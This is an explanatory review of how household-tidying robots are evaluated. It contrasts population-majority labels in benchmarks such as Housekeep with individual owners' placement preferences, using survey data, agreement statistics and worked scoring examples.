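# Judging household tidying by where each person wants things to go

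## What makes a tidied room correct?

A tidying robot picks up objects that are out of place in a home and puts them where they belong, which depends on whose home it is. One person keeps shirts in a dresser drawer, another keeps them on a shelf, and another hangs them in a closet. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) use these examples in *TidyBot* to argue that no single answer suits everybody, and they attribute the differences to personal taste and cultural background. A robot that puts a clean shirt in the drawer has tidied it correctly in the first person's home but not in the other two.

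### The rearrangement task

Robotics researchers treat tidying as a case of *rearrangement*, which means turning a starting arrangement of objects into a goal arrangement. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this task as a common test for embodied AI, the study of AI systems that act through a real or simulated body. In the paper's definition, the room begins in a state s₀, which records the position and orientation of every object and movable part. The robot, relying on its own sensors, must bring the room to any state in a set of acceptable goal states, S*. Predicates can describe this set. These are yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, such as the plate being on the table and the fridge door being closed.

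Batra and colleagues recommend scoring by completion percentage, the share of such tests that the final room passes. The tolerance can vary by object, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. They add a "do no harm" test, so a robot that gets its target objects right but wrecks the rest of the room scores zero.

The robot normally receives a goal specification rather than S* itself. This may be a set of coordinates, a picture, a sentence, a list of predicates, or a look around the room before anyone disturbed it. A photograph does not show what is inside a closed cabinet, and a sentence usually fits several arrangements. For example, "Put the shirt away" fits the drawer, the shelf and the closet. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) lists the specification of start and goal states among the things that the general formulation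 leaves unsettled. This is a large gap for tidying, because the definition works for any S* and does not specify who should choose it.

A *receptacle* is a surface or container that can hold an object, such as a shelf, a drawer or a counter. A *placement* is the pairing of an object with a receptacle. The room can matter as well as the furniture, since a fruit basket suits a kitchen counter better than a bathroom one. A *success detector* is a program or model that checks from the end state whether the robot did the task correctly. In a simulator, the detector can read the exact position of everything. In a real home, it usually has to work from camera images, and Batra and colleagues expected automatic checking there to be very hard because objects touch and hide one another.

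### Four sources of a goal

A goal's format doesn't depend on its source. A predicate such as "the shirt is in the drawer" reads the same whether it came from the owner, a contest organiser or a survey. There are four main sources, and they differ greatly in how much effort they require.

The most literal option is to set a target for every object. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) does this in simulation. An agent, the software that controls the simulated robot, explores a room in its goal state and then leaves. A program moves, opens or closes between one and five objects, and the agent returns to restore the room. A moved object counts as restored if the box around it and the box around its target position share at least half the total volume the two boxes cover. The strictest score requires every object to match. A more lenient score is the share of changed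 objects that the agent fixed, but it falls to zero if the agent also disturbed something that had been right.

This standard is exact and takes almost no work to set up in simulation. Because objects could be moved to arbitrary locations, a program generated all 6,000 rearrangements across 120 rooms. The goal room is therefore "correct" only because it came first, and nobody would call it tidy. If the targets have to reflect where objects belong, a person must supply them. *RoboTidy* (2025) describes annotation object by object as prohibitively expensive for training and evaluation at scale, and Wu and colleagues call it tedious and impractical for a robot that should work on its own.

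It takes less work for the benchmark's designers to write a rule. At the World Robot Challenge 2020, held in Japan in September 2021, the organisers sorted household items into categories such as food, kitchenware and tools, and gave each category a designated place. *World Robot Challenge 2020 — Partner Robot* (Matsushima, Noguchi and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the team that came second, reports that robots had 15 minutes for the main tidying task, with about 20 items to clear. The Clean Up test in RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024) similarly awards 100 points for an object at the appropriate location and deducts 50 for one at the wrong location.

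A few organisers can write such a rulebook and give every team the same test, but a place counts as correct only because the organisers chose it. A team loses 30 points on the RoboCup sheet if someone tells the robot an object's category or where to put it, though an owner would naturally do this at home. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020) describes a less strict task from an earlier contest, "Tidy Up Here", in which the robot could ask its operator where an unknown object should go.

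Designers can also have other people write the goal definitions. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a simulation benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had lay annotators write the start and goal conditions in a simple predicate language. The conditions refer to objects and their states rather than exact coordinates, so many physical end states can satisfy one definition, which is an improvement over a single target pose. This approach takes crowd labour and some checking; five experienced annotators reviewed a sample of the annotations and approved more than 96.8% of them. Their approval is evidence that the definitions are reasonable, but much weaker evidence that a particular family would have written the same ones, and the benchmark has only one definition per activity.

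A third source is the *population norm*, which takes the placement that most people in a sample call correct as the standard for everyone. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) accepts a placement when more than half of the annotators call it correct. Its 372 participants spent 1,633 hours supplying the answers. Once collected, the same answers can be used for any number of homes without asking the people who live there.

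The remaining source is the person who lives there. A *user-specific preference* is where a particular person wants an object to go. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) contrasts work on such preferences with work that assumes a universal notion of tidiness. Wu and colleagues ask the user for a handful of written examples and have a language model generalise from them. This takes little effort per person, but it must be repeated for each new person.

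A robot can spare the owner even that by treating an earlier arrangement as the preference. Batra and colleagues describe a robot that has already experienced the kitchen when it was clean and whose instruction after a messy evening amounts to "make it like it was before". How well this works depends on how tidy the kitchen was. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that real household scenes may already contain misplaced objects, while earlier methods typically assumed that whatever the robot observed was otherwise in order. A mug that somebody forgot on the bookshelf doesn't show that the owner wants mugs there. The same paper adds that some objects should stay unplaced because they have no part in the organisation the user intends. Any scheme that assigns every object a destination leaves out this possibility.

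### Moved, sensible, wanted

The question "Did the robot put the shirt away correctly?" combines a physical question, a question about common sense and a question about what one person wants. Suppose the owner keeps shirts in the drawer. If the gripper slips and the shirt lands on the carpet, the robot has failed physically. If the shirt ends up in the oven, the robot has moved it successfully, but to a place that makes no sense. If it ends up folded on a shelf, the place is sensible, but this owner does not want it there.

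The place where someone wants an object may not seem sensible to anyone else. For example, someone may hang tomorrow's shirt over a kitchen chair every evening. Most visitors would take it for clutter, but a robot that puts it away makes the room worse for the shirt's owner, whose opinion is the only one that counts.

Matsushima and colleagues explain that a team in the World Robot Challenge earned points for storing an item anywhere and more points for storing it in the designated place. The score therefore distinguishes moving an object from choosing its destination, but it can't show whether a destination is sensible or wanted, because the organisers' rule replaces both judgements and no one lives in the arena.

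*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a paper on success detectors, makes a related distinction between execution failures, where an attempted action does not produce the intended result, and planning failures, where the intended action was already inappropriate. A robot that plans to put the shirt on the wrong shelf and sets it down there gently has failed only in planning. *FailBench* covers only execution failures, so a high score on it would be evidence that a detector can recognize problems such as a slipping gripper, but not that it can recognize a wrong choice of shelf.

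In principle, a camera image can settle the physical question, because it shows where the shirt ended up. Current models are still unreliable at judging such facts. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 models the instruction and the recording for 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. Most tidying looks like the easier kind, but this is an extrapolation, since every robot in the benchmark was an arm working at a tabletop.

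Detectors can do much better in familiar settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out episodes from one model of robot arm. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots, the detector had a 0.89 probability of scoring a random success above a random failure, about the same as the base model without Chen's training. These are errors of perception, which sharper images, better camera angles and better models can reduce. In *FailBench*, cropping the picture to the region that decided the outcome improved the best model's result by about two percentage points.

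None of that shows what the owner wants. Chen's detector takes in the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and, where they exist, final frames from extra cameras. Two bedrooms could look alike, each with a shirt on the shelf and the instruction "put the shirt away", while one owner wants shirts on the shelf and the other wants them in the drawer. The inputs would be the same but the correct verdicts would be opposite, so a detector that uses only those inputs must be wrong about one of the homes, however good its vision. In the notation of the rearrangement task, the acceptable set S* varies with the household, which the input doesn't identify. A *user-blind detector* is a success detector that receives no information about whose home it is judging.

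Sensible placement falls somewhere in between. The image shows the location and general knowledge about homes provides the rest, so a model with no information about the owner can still rule out the oven as a sensible place.

The argument about the bedrooms is weaker in two cases. First, the instruction may already state the preference. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a robot reasoning model (Graesser and Xu, 2026), illustrates success detection with the command "put the blue pen into the black pen holder". That command specifies the receptacle, so the only remaining question is whether the pen is in it. "Tidy the bedroom" leaves the choice of where things go to the robot. Second, the image may also include *scene context*, which is evidence about a user's preferences from earlier arrangements or from objects already in place. Five other shirts on a shelf strongly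 suggest that the owner wants shirts there, though the owner may have left them there in a hurry. The camera also can't see what is inside a closed drawer.

### What depends on the verdict

Robots act on verdicts about whether a task succeeded, so a wrong standard can lead to wrong actions as well as misleading results. Graesser and Xu say a robot uses success detection to choose between retrying a failed attempt and going on to the next stage of its plan. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google's announcement of the successor model, Hansen and Xu (2026) call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their examples are tightening a light bulb and tying a trash bag, tasks whose end point hardly varies with the owner. The end point of tidying does vary, because it depends on where the owner wants things to go. The robot built by Wu and colleagues stops when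 no objects remain on the floor. This purely physical test is enough because the robot has already chosen each receptacle from the user's own examples.

Navasardyan and colleagues note that verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as filters on training data and as a way to rank competing control policies, and that developers typically treat them as ground truth. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) connected their failure detector to a robot control system that relies on a language model, and task success rose both in simulation and on a real robot. However, verdicts can also make a robot's behaviour worse if they apply the wrong standard.

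If the owner wants shirts in the drawer but the detector also accepts the shelf, a robot that puts a shirt on the shelf will move on to the socks without correcting its mistake. The recording enters the training data as a success, and if the developers use the detector's output as a reward, training makes the robot more likely to choose the shelf next time. If the owner wants shirts on the shelf but the detector accepts only the drawer, the robot will move a correctly placed shirt off the shelf, and the correct placement will enter the training data as a failure.

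## How much do people differ in where they keep things?

A single standard would do little harm if most households kept their things in the same places. Some researchers have visited homes to learn how people organise them, others have asked people to arrange rooms on a screen, and one recent collection of placement habits came from a language model. The home studies are better at explaining people's choices than at measuring how much those choices differ. The best evidence of that variation is an online survey.

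### Inside people's homes

*Exploring the role of robots in home organization* (Pantofaru, Takayama and colleagues, 2012) is an early study from Willow Garage, a robotics company in California. The researchers interviewed people about what worked and what failed in organising their homes, and about family dynamics and practical limits. They used need finding, a way of learning what people need before designing a product. They turned the interviews into design frameworks, which they offered as hypotheses to test with future robot prototypes. Interviews like these can explain why a storage system fails in one family, but they don't measure how often two families would put the same object in different places.

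Zarabi's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Storing, Caring and Sharing*, used interviews, observation, home tours and photo diaries to study how people tidy, store, retrieve and share things. Zarabi concludes that home technology should let people categorise things in different ways and should take account of the emotions attached to the use of space. This is a problem for any rule that gives each category of object one place. A souvenir mug may be kitchenware to one person and a keepsake to another, so they would look for it in different rooms.

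Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, studied kitchens in people's homes because most robotics research took place in laboratories and left out real users. They published a dataset of real kitchens and tested it on the problem of returning objects to their places. Smarr, Long and colleagues, in *Understanding younger and older adults' needs for home organization support*, surveyed and interviewed ten younger and ten older adults. They list lost time, lost money and strained relationships among the possible effects of a disorganised home, and note that little empirical research exists on what people need. Twenty participants are enough to reveal a range of needs, but too few to show how storage varies with age.

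### The same objects, arranged by 63 people

Homes contain different objects and furniture, so a fair comparison requires people to arrange the same things in the same room. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, accepted by a conference in December 2025, describes an online test of this kind with 63 adults. They saw images of a kitchen and a living room and dragged each object into one of the available receptacles. They arranged each room once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout into one they preferred.

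The researchers compared the participants' final layouts in pairs, using the Jaccard index. This treats an arrangement as a set of placements. It divides the number of placements that two people share by the number of different placements that appear in either arrangement:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for arrangements with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For example, two participants whose kitchens the paper lists in full both put the cutlery in the drawers, the kettle on the countertop, the spice jar in the upper cupboards and the surface cleaner in the lower cabinet. But one kept apples, bananas and potatoes in the fridge, while the other put the fruit in a bowl on the kitchen island and the potatoes in the lower cabinet. They also put the crackers, shopping bags and tea towel in different places. Their two kitchens had 16 different placements in total and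 shared four of them, which gives a score of 0.25.

The mean over all pairs was 0.27, which means that two people who each place ten objects would agree on about four. The mean was higher for kitchens (0.33, or about five objects in ten) than for living rooms (0.22, or between three and four). The researchers suggest that kitchens have stronger conventions, such as keeping utensils near the stove, whereas a magazine could reasonably go on any of several living-room surfaces. Participants still agreed far more than they would have by placing objects at random, which would have produced about one match in ten because each room had at least eight receptacles.

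These figures also limit how well any single standard could have fitted the participants. If a share p of people choose the most popular receptacle for an object, two people picked at random will both choose it with probability p², so they must agree at least that often. If people agree on about 43% of objects, p averages at most about 0.65, the square root of 0.43. A robot that always used the most popular place would therefore have matched at most about two-thirds of the participants' placements, and fewer if some people who chose other places also agreed with each other.

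Some of this disagreement wouldn't matter to the people concerned. Each participant gave one place per object, and someone who put the crackers on the countertop might have been just as happy with the kitchen island. A *flexible preference* accepts several placements for the same object. One person may also arrange the same objects differently on two occasions, which PARSEC, a dataset of arrangements by real people, can show. And the participants were tidying rooms that weren't theirs. One of them put many of the living-room items on the coffee table because this person wouldn't store them in a living room at all.

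### Four reasons for a placement

The same study tried to explain the differences by supposing that people share four considerations but weigh them differently. *Spatial practicality* means putting an item where it fits the layout of the room. *Habitual convenience* means keeping the things a person uses often within easy reach. *Semantic coherence* means keeping things that serve the same task or purpose together. *Commonsense appropriateness* means putting things where other people would expect to find them.

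After arranging a room, participants rated their agreement with 12 statements, three for each construct, on a five-point scale. One statement for habitual convenience was "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Participants never saw the names of the constructs. They also rated their satisfaction with the arrangement from 0 to 100.

A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, found four groups that broadly matched the constructs and together accounted for 61% of the variation in the questionnaire answers. This doesn't mean that the constructs explain 61% of where people put things. The constructs also overlap. Keeping mugs near the kettle, for example, is convenient for someone who drinks tea every day and also suits the layout of the kitchen.

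Higher ratings on three of the constructs were associated with greater satisfaction. An increase of one standard deviation in spatial practicality roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction level, semantic coherence had a similar effect, and habitual convenience raised the odds by a factor of 1.9. The odds ratio for commonsense appropriateness was 1.6, but the data are compatible with no effect (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.90). In each model, the construct, room and task together explained only 10–20% of the variation in satisfaction. Adding differences between individual participants raised this to 70–77%, so satisfaction depended heavily on who was giving the rating.

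The weak result for common sense bears on whether a home can be judged by what most people do. Participants also rated the commonsense statements lower than the spatial and habitual ones, and only 7% of their written comments on satisfaction appealed to common sense, against 57% for spatial considerations. The researchers think common sense rules out unsafe or unhygienic places, and other considerations then decide among the rest. If they are right, knowing what most people expect would do little to help a robot choose among sensible places, such as the drawer and the shelf. However, the evidence comes from people's accounts of their own reasons, and people may follow conventions without noticing.

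To find out whether the constructs could generate an arrangement, the researchers turned each one into a score between 0 and 1 and added the scores together:

R(X; w) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

Here X is a complete arrangement, each f is its score on one construct, and the weights w come from one participant's questionnaire. The spatial score is higher when objects lie close to preferred positions estimated from earlier arrangements. The habitual score compares how often people use an object with how easy its receptacle is to reach. The semantic score is higher when related objects are close together and unrelated ones are apart. GPT-4 supplied the commonsense ratings. A planner then searched for the arrangement with the highest total.

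The researchers present results for four participants, whom they chose to represent different sets of weights. They measured *placement accuracy*, the share of objects the planner put where the reference arrangement has them, using each participant's own arrangement as the reference. The planner scored 0.80 and 0.90 for the two kitchens and 0.60 and 0.40 for the two living rooms. Both living-room participants had put the throw pillow on the sofa, but the planner put it in a decorative bowl.

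This is weak evidence that four weights can capture a person's preferences. It covers only 40 placements, 27 of them correct. The planner also relied on positions and usage patterns estimated using the from-scratch task, and the researchers report no comparison with a planner that used the average of everyone's weights. It is therefore unknown how much the questionnaire contributed to the accuracy. Some participants also gave reasons outside the four constructs, such as how a room looks and what other people would think of it.

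### Habits and preferences

A habit is a pattern in where an object tends to end up, and it may not match the owner's preference. Someone who often leaves a mug on a desk may want it there, or may keep forgetting it and be glad if a robot took it back to the kitchen. Despite its name, "habitual convenience" in the survey is a kind of preference, because participants deliberately chose places with their routines in mind. The survey paper also draws on psychological research showing that actions repeated in a familiar setting become automatic. Someone who puts a mug down automatically may not have decided that it belongs there.

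*User-Centric Object Navigation* (Wang, Zhu and Dong, 2026) introduces UcON, a benchmark in which a simulated robot looks for objects placed according to a resident's habits. It contains about 22,600 habits covering 489 object categories. GPT-4 wrote the habits and suggested matching locations, so none of the habits come from observing homes. A simulator then checked that each placement was physically possible, and GPT-4 checked that it agreed with the habit.

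When 26 people reviewed the results, they judged 98.5% of the habits feasible and 96.7% of the placements consistent with the habits. Wang and colleagues call this a check of plausibility and don't claim that the collection matches the distribution of habits in real homes. A reviewer can find it plausible that a stranger leaves books on the sofa even if the reviewer never does. The 22,600 habits are therefore useful for testing, but they don't measure how much people differ.

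UcON's example of a coffee bean jar mixes habits and preferences. One entry describes a user who likes to keep the beans near the breakfast table, which is a preference. Another describes a user who often forgets to return items to their storage place, which is a habit and implies that the jar is out of its proper place. A robot looking for the jar can use both entries to find it. A tidying robot should leave the jar by the table in the first case but put it away in the second.

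Wang and colleagues found that existing navigation methods did worse in these homes than on other benchmarks, and that most of them improved when given the habits in words. Because the researchers had placed the objects to fit those habits, the improvement is evidence that navigation software can use such information when it is true, but it doesn't show how often common sense fails in real homes.

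A record of a real kitchen shows how somebody lives, including clutter, so it may not show where they want things to go. In the survey, participants arranged the objects deliberately and could correct a layout they disliked, so their answers are closer to their preferences, but the home was imaginary. A robot could get better evidence by asking the owner or watching what the owner moves while tidying.

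Even a clear preference may apply only on some occasions. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a study of how robots use memories of their users, treats "my movie night setup" as an arrangement preference and "my remote work setup" as a personal routine. A mug may belong on the desk during working hours and in the kitchen afterwards, and a single photograph of the desk would not show that its place changes.

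### Whose wish counts in a shared home

One resident may hang tomorrow's shirt over a kitchen chair that another wants to sit on. In the notation of the rearrangement task, each resident has their own set S* of acceptable arrangements. Unless these sets overlap, the robot can't satisfy the whole household, however well it knows each person. If the two kitchen participants described above moved in together, they would have to agree on where to keep six of the ten objects, or fewer if either was flexible about some of them.

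Families can manage these differences without everyone wanting the same thing. Zarabi describes households that manage shared resources by allocating surfaces to people, letting whoever comes first use them, or compromising. A robot would need different information in each case. Where people have their own surfaces, it must identify whose shelf it is. Where the first comer has priority, it should leave a half-finished puzzle on the dining table even if someone else would like the table clear. A compromise may be impossible to infer from any one person's preferences, because it may be an arrangement nobody would have chosen alone. Zarabi also recommends different levels of privacy for family members, and a robot that opens every drawer to learn where things go could easily violate that privacy.

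Having the robot do what an object's owner wants may not be a simpler rule. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated robots can follow requests that depend on ownership, such as "find Lily's backpack". The benchmark has more than 2,000 episodes in over 30 photorealistic homes. The researchers assigned objects to invented people and had GPT-4.1 write a description of who owned what. In the easy episodes, each person owns one object. In the hard ones, people own several objects and share some of them, with an average of 4.6 shared objects out of 6.4. Human participants who controlled the robot reached the right object in 64% of episodes, compared with 29% for the better of the two automated methods.

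Ownership in PersONAL is artificial, so the benchmark can't show how real families divide their belongings. Its homes include a washbasin with one owner and a fireplace that belongs to two people, Brycen and Roman. Joint ownership causes no conflict in a search, since a robot looking for Roman's fireplace should go to the same spot as one looking for Brycen's. It can cause conflict in tidying if, for example, the two share a blanket that one wants on the sofa and the other wants in a cupboard.

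UcON avoids the conflict in a similar way. Its robot may be told about contradictory habits of one or several users, and it has to look around for evidence of which habit fits the scene. This works because the robot is searching for an object that is already somewhere. A robot deciding where to put an object has no such fact to discover, so it needs a rule about whose wish to follow, and neither benchmark tests such a rule.

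The owner's wish is a sensible default for a toothbrush or a backpack, since where these go hardly affects anyone else. It is a weaker guide for a bicycle in a narrow hallway, where everyone has to get past, and it doesn't settle where to put a dining table that three people own. The robot also can't work out where a person wants an object just from knowing that they own it.

### Preferences that change

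Some placements change on a schedule. Wang and colleagues give the example of coffee beans that stay near the kettle on weekdays and on the breakfast table at weekends. Both places are correct, but a robot that averaged over the week would put the beans near the kettle even on Sundays. Other changes follow an event. Ziliotto and colleagues imagine a user who buys a new mug and tells the robot to store it in a particular cabinet, and note that current robot datasets leave out such changes. In the survey, one participant mentioned a toddler when explaining a kitchen arrangement, and that kind of reason will disappear as the child grows.

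None of the numbers above measures how fast preferences change. Survey participants completed all four arrangements in one session, which took a median of about 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generated habits can't fully capture how real behaviour evolves. Smarr's younger and older adults could differ because of their generation or living situation as much as their age, so comparing them wouldn't show how one person's needs develop either.

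To measure change, researchers would have to return to the same homes and ask people why things had moved, because observation alone doesn't show the cause. If a mug that was kept in the cupboard has been on the desk for a week, its owner may have changed their mind, may be working to a deadline, or may not have tidied up. A robot that learns from every such change will treat clutter as a preference. If it waits too long to learn, it will keep returning the mug to the cupboard after the owner has stopped wanting it there.

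## Whose standard does the Housekeep benchmark apply?

Learning one household's preferences takes repeated contact with its residents, which Kant and colleagues avoided when they built Housekeep in 2022. Their simulated robot enters an unfamiliar house without instructions, looks for misplaced objects and moves them to better receptacles. They defined which receptacles are better by a population norm rather than by any resident's wishes.

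### The question behind the labels

Kant and colleagues recruited their 372 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw one object, one type of room and the receptacles in that room, and dragged each receptacle into one of three columns. "Before" was for places where people commonly leave the object in a messy house, "After" was for places where they are likely to store it in a clean one, and "Implausible" was for places where it is unlikely to be found in any house. The researchers treat these columns as the labels *misplaced*, *correct* and *implausible*. Workers also ranked the receptacles in the Before and After columns from best to worst.

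The study covered 268 object categories and 17 room types, or 4,556 object-room pairs, and ten workers judged each pair. Each task contained ten randomly chosen pairs and took 21 minutes on average. Workers averaged about 12 tasks each, or about 120 of the 4,556 pairs. Nobody described a whole home, so the labels combine many people's answers.

The instructions asked workers where the object is "likely to be placed/stored in this room in a clean house", not where they keep it themselves. Someone who stores bread in the fridge but knows that most people don't could truthfully leave the fridge out of the After column. The instructions also told workers that their preferences might vary and that the study aimed to capture this diversity, so some may have answered for themselves and others for a typical household. The answers don't show which. Asking about a typical house probably makes the answers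 more alike, since people who organize their own kitchens differently can still share an idea of a normal kitchen.

A sample response in the instructions may also have influenced the workers. It listed the kitchen counter and a cabinet as the right places for a salt shaker, listed the kitchen table as a place where somebody had left it by mistake, and ruled out the sink. Plenty of families keep salt on the table on purpose, but if most workers followed the example, a robot in Housekeep would earn credit for removing it.

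Other instructions removed distinctions that matter in real homes. Workers had to assume that plates were clean, fruit was fresh and packaged food was unopened, so the labels can't show that someone prefers to keep jam in the cupboard until it's opened and in the fridge afterwards. A cabinet counted as one receptacle whether the object was inside it or on top.

Workers also judged each room separately. A worker shown scissors and a bedroom had to consider where in that bedroom the scissors might go, even if the worker kept their own in the kitchen. Workers could leave the After column empty, as the instructions recommended for a fork in a bathroom, but for many objects they found a reasonable place in several rooms. Kant and colleagues note that a program ranking rooms at random did fairly well against the labels, because many rooms contain at least one correct receptacle for any given object.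 The labels are much less strict than an owner who keeps all the scissors in one kitchen drawer.

### From ten answers to one label

For an object o and a receptacle r, let c(o, r) be the share of annotators who put the receptacle in the correct column, and m(o, r) the share who put it in the misplaced column. The object is correctly placed if c(o, r) > 0.5 and misplaced if m(o, r) > 0.5. With ten annotators, each label requires at least six votes.

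Suppose ten workers consider a box of cereal in a kitchen and vote as follows. The votes are invented, but the labels follow from the rule.

| Receptacle | Votes for correct | Votes for misplaced | Votes for implausible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cabinet | 9 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Counter | 6 | 4 | 0 | Correct |
| Shelf | 5 | 4 | 1 | Neither |
| Table | 3 | 7 | 0 | Misplaced |
| Fridge | 1 | 2 | 7 | Neither |

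The cabinet and the counter both earn full credit because the rule allows more than one correct answer, not because every worker is happy with either place. Four of the ten workers regard cereal on the counter as mess, but a robot that puts it there still succeeds. A robot that chooses the shelf fails, just as it would by choosing the fridge, even though half of the workers would accept the shelf. The robot would also treat cereal on the table as a mistake, although three people keep it there.

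Ten votes are also a small sample, so a different group of ten could easily have reversed a close decision. If 60% of all potential workers would approve of a placement, there is about a 37% chance that it gets fewer than six votes from a random group of ten. If only 40% would approve, there is still about a 17% chance that it gets six or more and is labeled correct. Labels are much more stable when opinion is lopsided. A placement with 80% support gets fewer than six votes only about 3% of the time. These figures assume that each worker answers independently.

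Kant and colleagues use the labels to create the mess as well as to score the cleaning. Each test, or episode, places seven to ten objects in a simulated house, three to five of them on receptacles that the majority called misplaced. The generator first removes any object that has no correct receptacle in that house, including any object for which the workers formed no majority on an available receptacle. This makes every episode solvable, but it also leaves out some of the objects people disagree about most.

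### How far the workers agreed

To check the quality of the answers, Kant and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance. If P is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each category. If 20% of all answers were "correct", 40% "misplaced" and 40% "implausible", two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree 36% of the time (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²). If real raters agreed 60% of the time, kappa would be (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.38. By the usual convention, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Two raters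 with "fair" agreement can still give different answers for four receptacles in ten.

About 90% of the Housekeep data showed fair to moderate agreement. The researchers calculated this after keeping only the eight of ten annotations that agreed best with one another, which makes the workers look more united than they were. If ten workers split eight to two on a receptacle, 64% of the possible pairs agree, but dropping the two dissenters raises that to 100%. If they split six to four, dropping two of the minority raises the share from 47% to 57%.

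Dropping outliers makes sense in crowd work because some people click through a task without reading it. But a careful worker who arranges their kitchen unusually also looks like an outlier, and agreement alone can't distinguish the two. Losing that worker does little harm to a benchmark of common sense, but people who disagree with the majority are among the most interesting participants in a study of how preferences differ.

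The labels seem to count every annotator's choices. Kant and colleagues define a correct receptacle as one chosen by at least six annotators, and in one place they specify six out of ten. By the paper's description, then, the trimming affects the reported agreement but not the labels that decide whether a robot has succeeded. The published kappa therefore describes a group whose members agreed with each other more than the full group that set the standard did.

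Agreement was higher for sporting goods, tools and stationery. The researchers' explanation is that these have specific places, such as a garage or an office desk. Agreement was low for fruit, medicine and packaged food. The researchers note that packaged food can reasonably go in cabinets, on shelves, on counters or in the fridge.

Kant and colleagues conclude that the data are a high-quality source of ground truth on which most annotators agree. That conclusion is reasonable for a hammer but less so for a banana. The kappa for each object also covers every receptacle in every room, including easy cases, such as whether a fork belongs in the bathroom, on which most people should agree. Agreement about where in the kitchen an object belongs could well be lower than the overall figure.

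### A perfect score that a third of the workers reject

Housekeep has four measures of how well the robot has tidied. *Episode success* is 1 if every object in the episode ends up in a correct place and 0 otherwise. This counts objects that were already correct at the start, so a robot can fail by moving something it should have left alone.

The other measures cover the objects that were misplaced at the start and any others that the robot picked up. *Object success* is the share of these that end up in a correct place. *Soft object success* replaces the yes-or-no label with the share of annotators who called the final placement correct. If Φ(o) is the receptacle where object o ends up and the robot is responsible for n objects, the two scores are:

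Object success = (number of objects with c(o, Φ(o)) > 0.5) / n

Soft object success = (sum of c(o, Φ(o)) over those objects) / n

*Rearrange quality* uses the workers' rankings. It gives a misplaced object 0 and a correctly placed one a score based on reciprocal ranks, where first place is worth 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on. A robot that always finds an acceptable receptacle but rarely the favourite one would do well on object success and poorly on rearrange quality.

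If a robot moves three objects to places approved by nine, six and three of the ten workers, its episode success is 0 because the last placement lacks a majority. Its object success is 0.67, since two of the three placements have a majority, and its soft object success is 0.60, the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

Kant and colleagues tested an "oracle", a simulated robot that starts with a complete map of the house and knows the workers' answers, to find the highest scores a real method could reach. It scored 1.00 on episode success and object success. On soft object success it scored only 0.65 with familiar kinds of objects and 0.64 with unfamiliar ones, and on rearrange quality it scored 0.63 and 0.61 in the same two tests. The researchers explain that these scores fall short of 1 because people don't fully agree about the correct receptacles.

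A robot can satisfy the majority rule perfectly while about 35% of the workers' judgements go against its placements. The same disagreement limits the accuracy of a user-blind detector that applies the majority's answer to each of those workers.

A score of 0.65 is also lower than it may look. A placement needs at least six votes out of ten to count as correct, so a robot with perfect object success can't score below 0.60. About half or more of the oracle's placements must have had exactly six votes, or the average would have been above 0.65. Many of the benchmark's "correct" answers are therefore close decisions that another ten workers could have reversed.

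The oracle might not have chosen the most popular receptacle every time. Kant and colleagues write that it ranked receptacles by human preferences, which could mean the workers' rankings or the number of votes. A robot that always chose the receptacle with the most votes might score somewhat higher than 0.65, but it still couldn't satisfy all the workers when they disagreed.

The score also doesn't mean that 65% of real owners would be satisfied. The workers were judging what is likely in a clean house, some may have been careless, and none had to live with the result. The actual share could be lower if people's own habits vary more than their ideas about a typical home, or higher if many owners would accept a placement they wouldn't have predicted.

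Disagreement also builds up over a whole house. An average episode requires about four rearrangements. If a worker has an independent 0.65 chance of approving each one, the worker approves all four only about 18% of the time. Independence is a rough assumption, since someone with conventional tastes will tend to agree with the majority about everything. Even so, a robot with an episode success of 1.00 would often leave at least one object where a particular person thinks it doesn't belong.

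The robot that Kant and colleagues built in 2022 performed far worse than the oracle. It judged which receptacles suited an object using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a small network that the researchers had trained on part of the workers' answers. Its object success was 0.30 for familiar kinds of objects and 0.23 for unfamiliar ones, and it completed only about 1% of episodes. A perfect map of the house raised object success to 0.44 for familiar kinds of objects, so part of the problem was finding things. Even with the map, more than half of these objects ended up in the wrong place because the robot misjudged what was out of place or where it should go.

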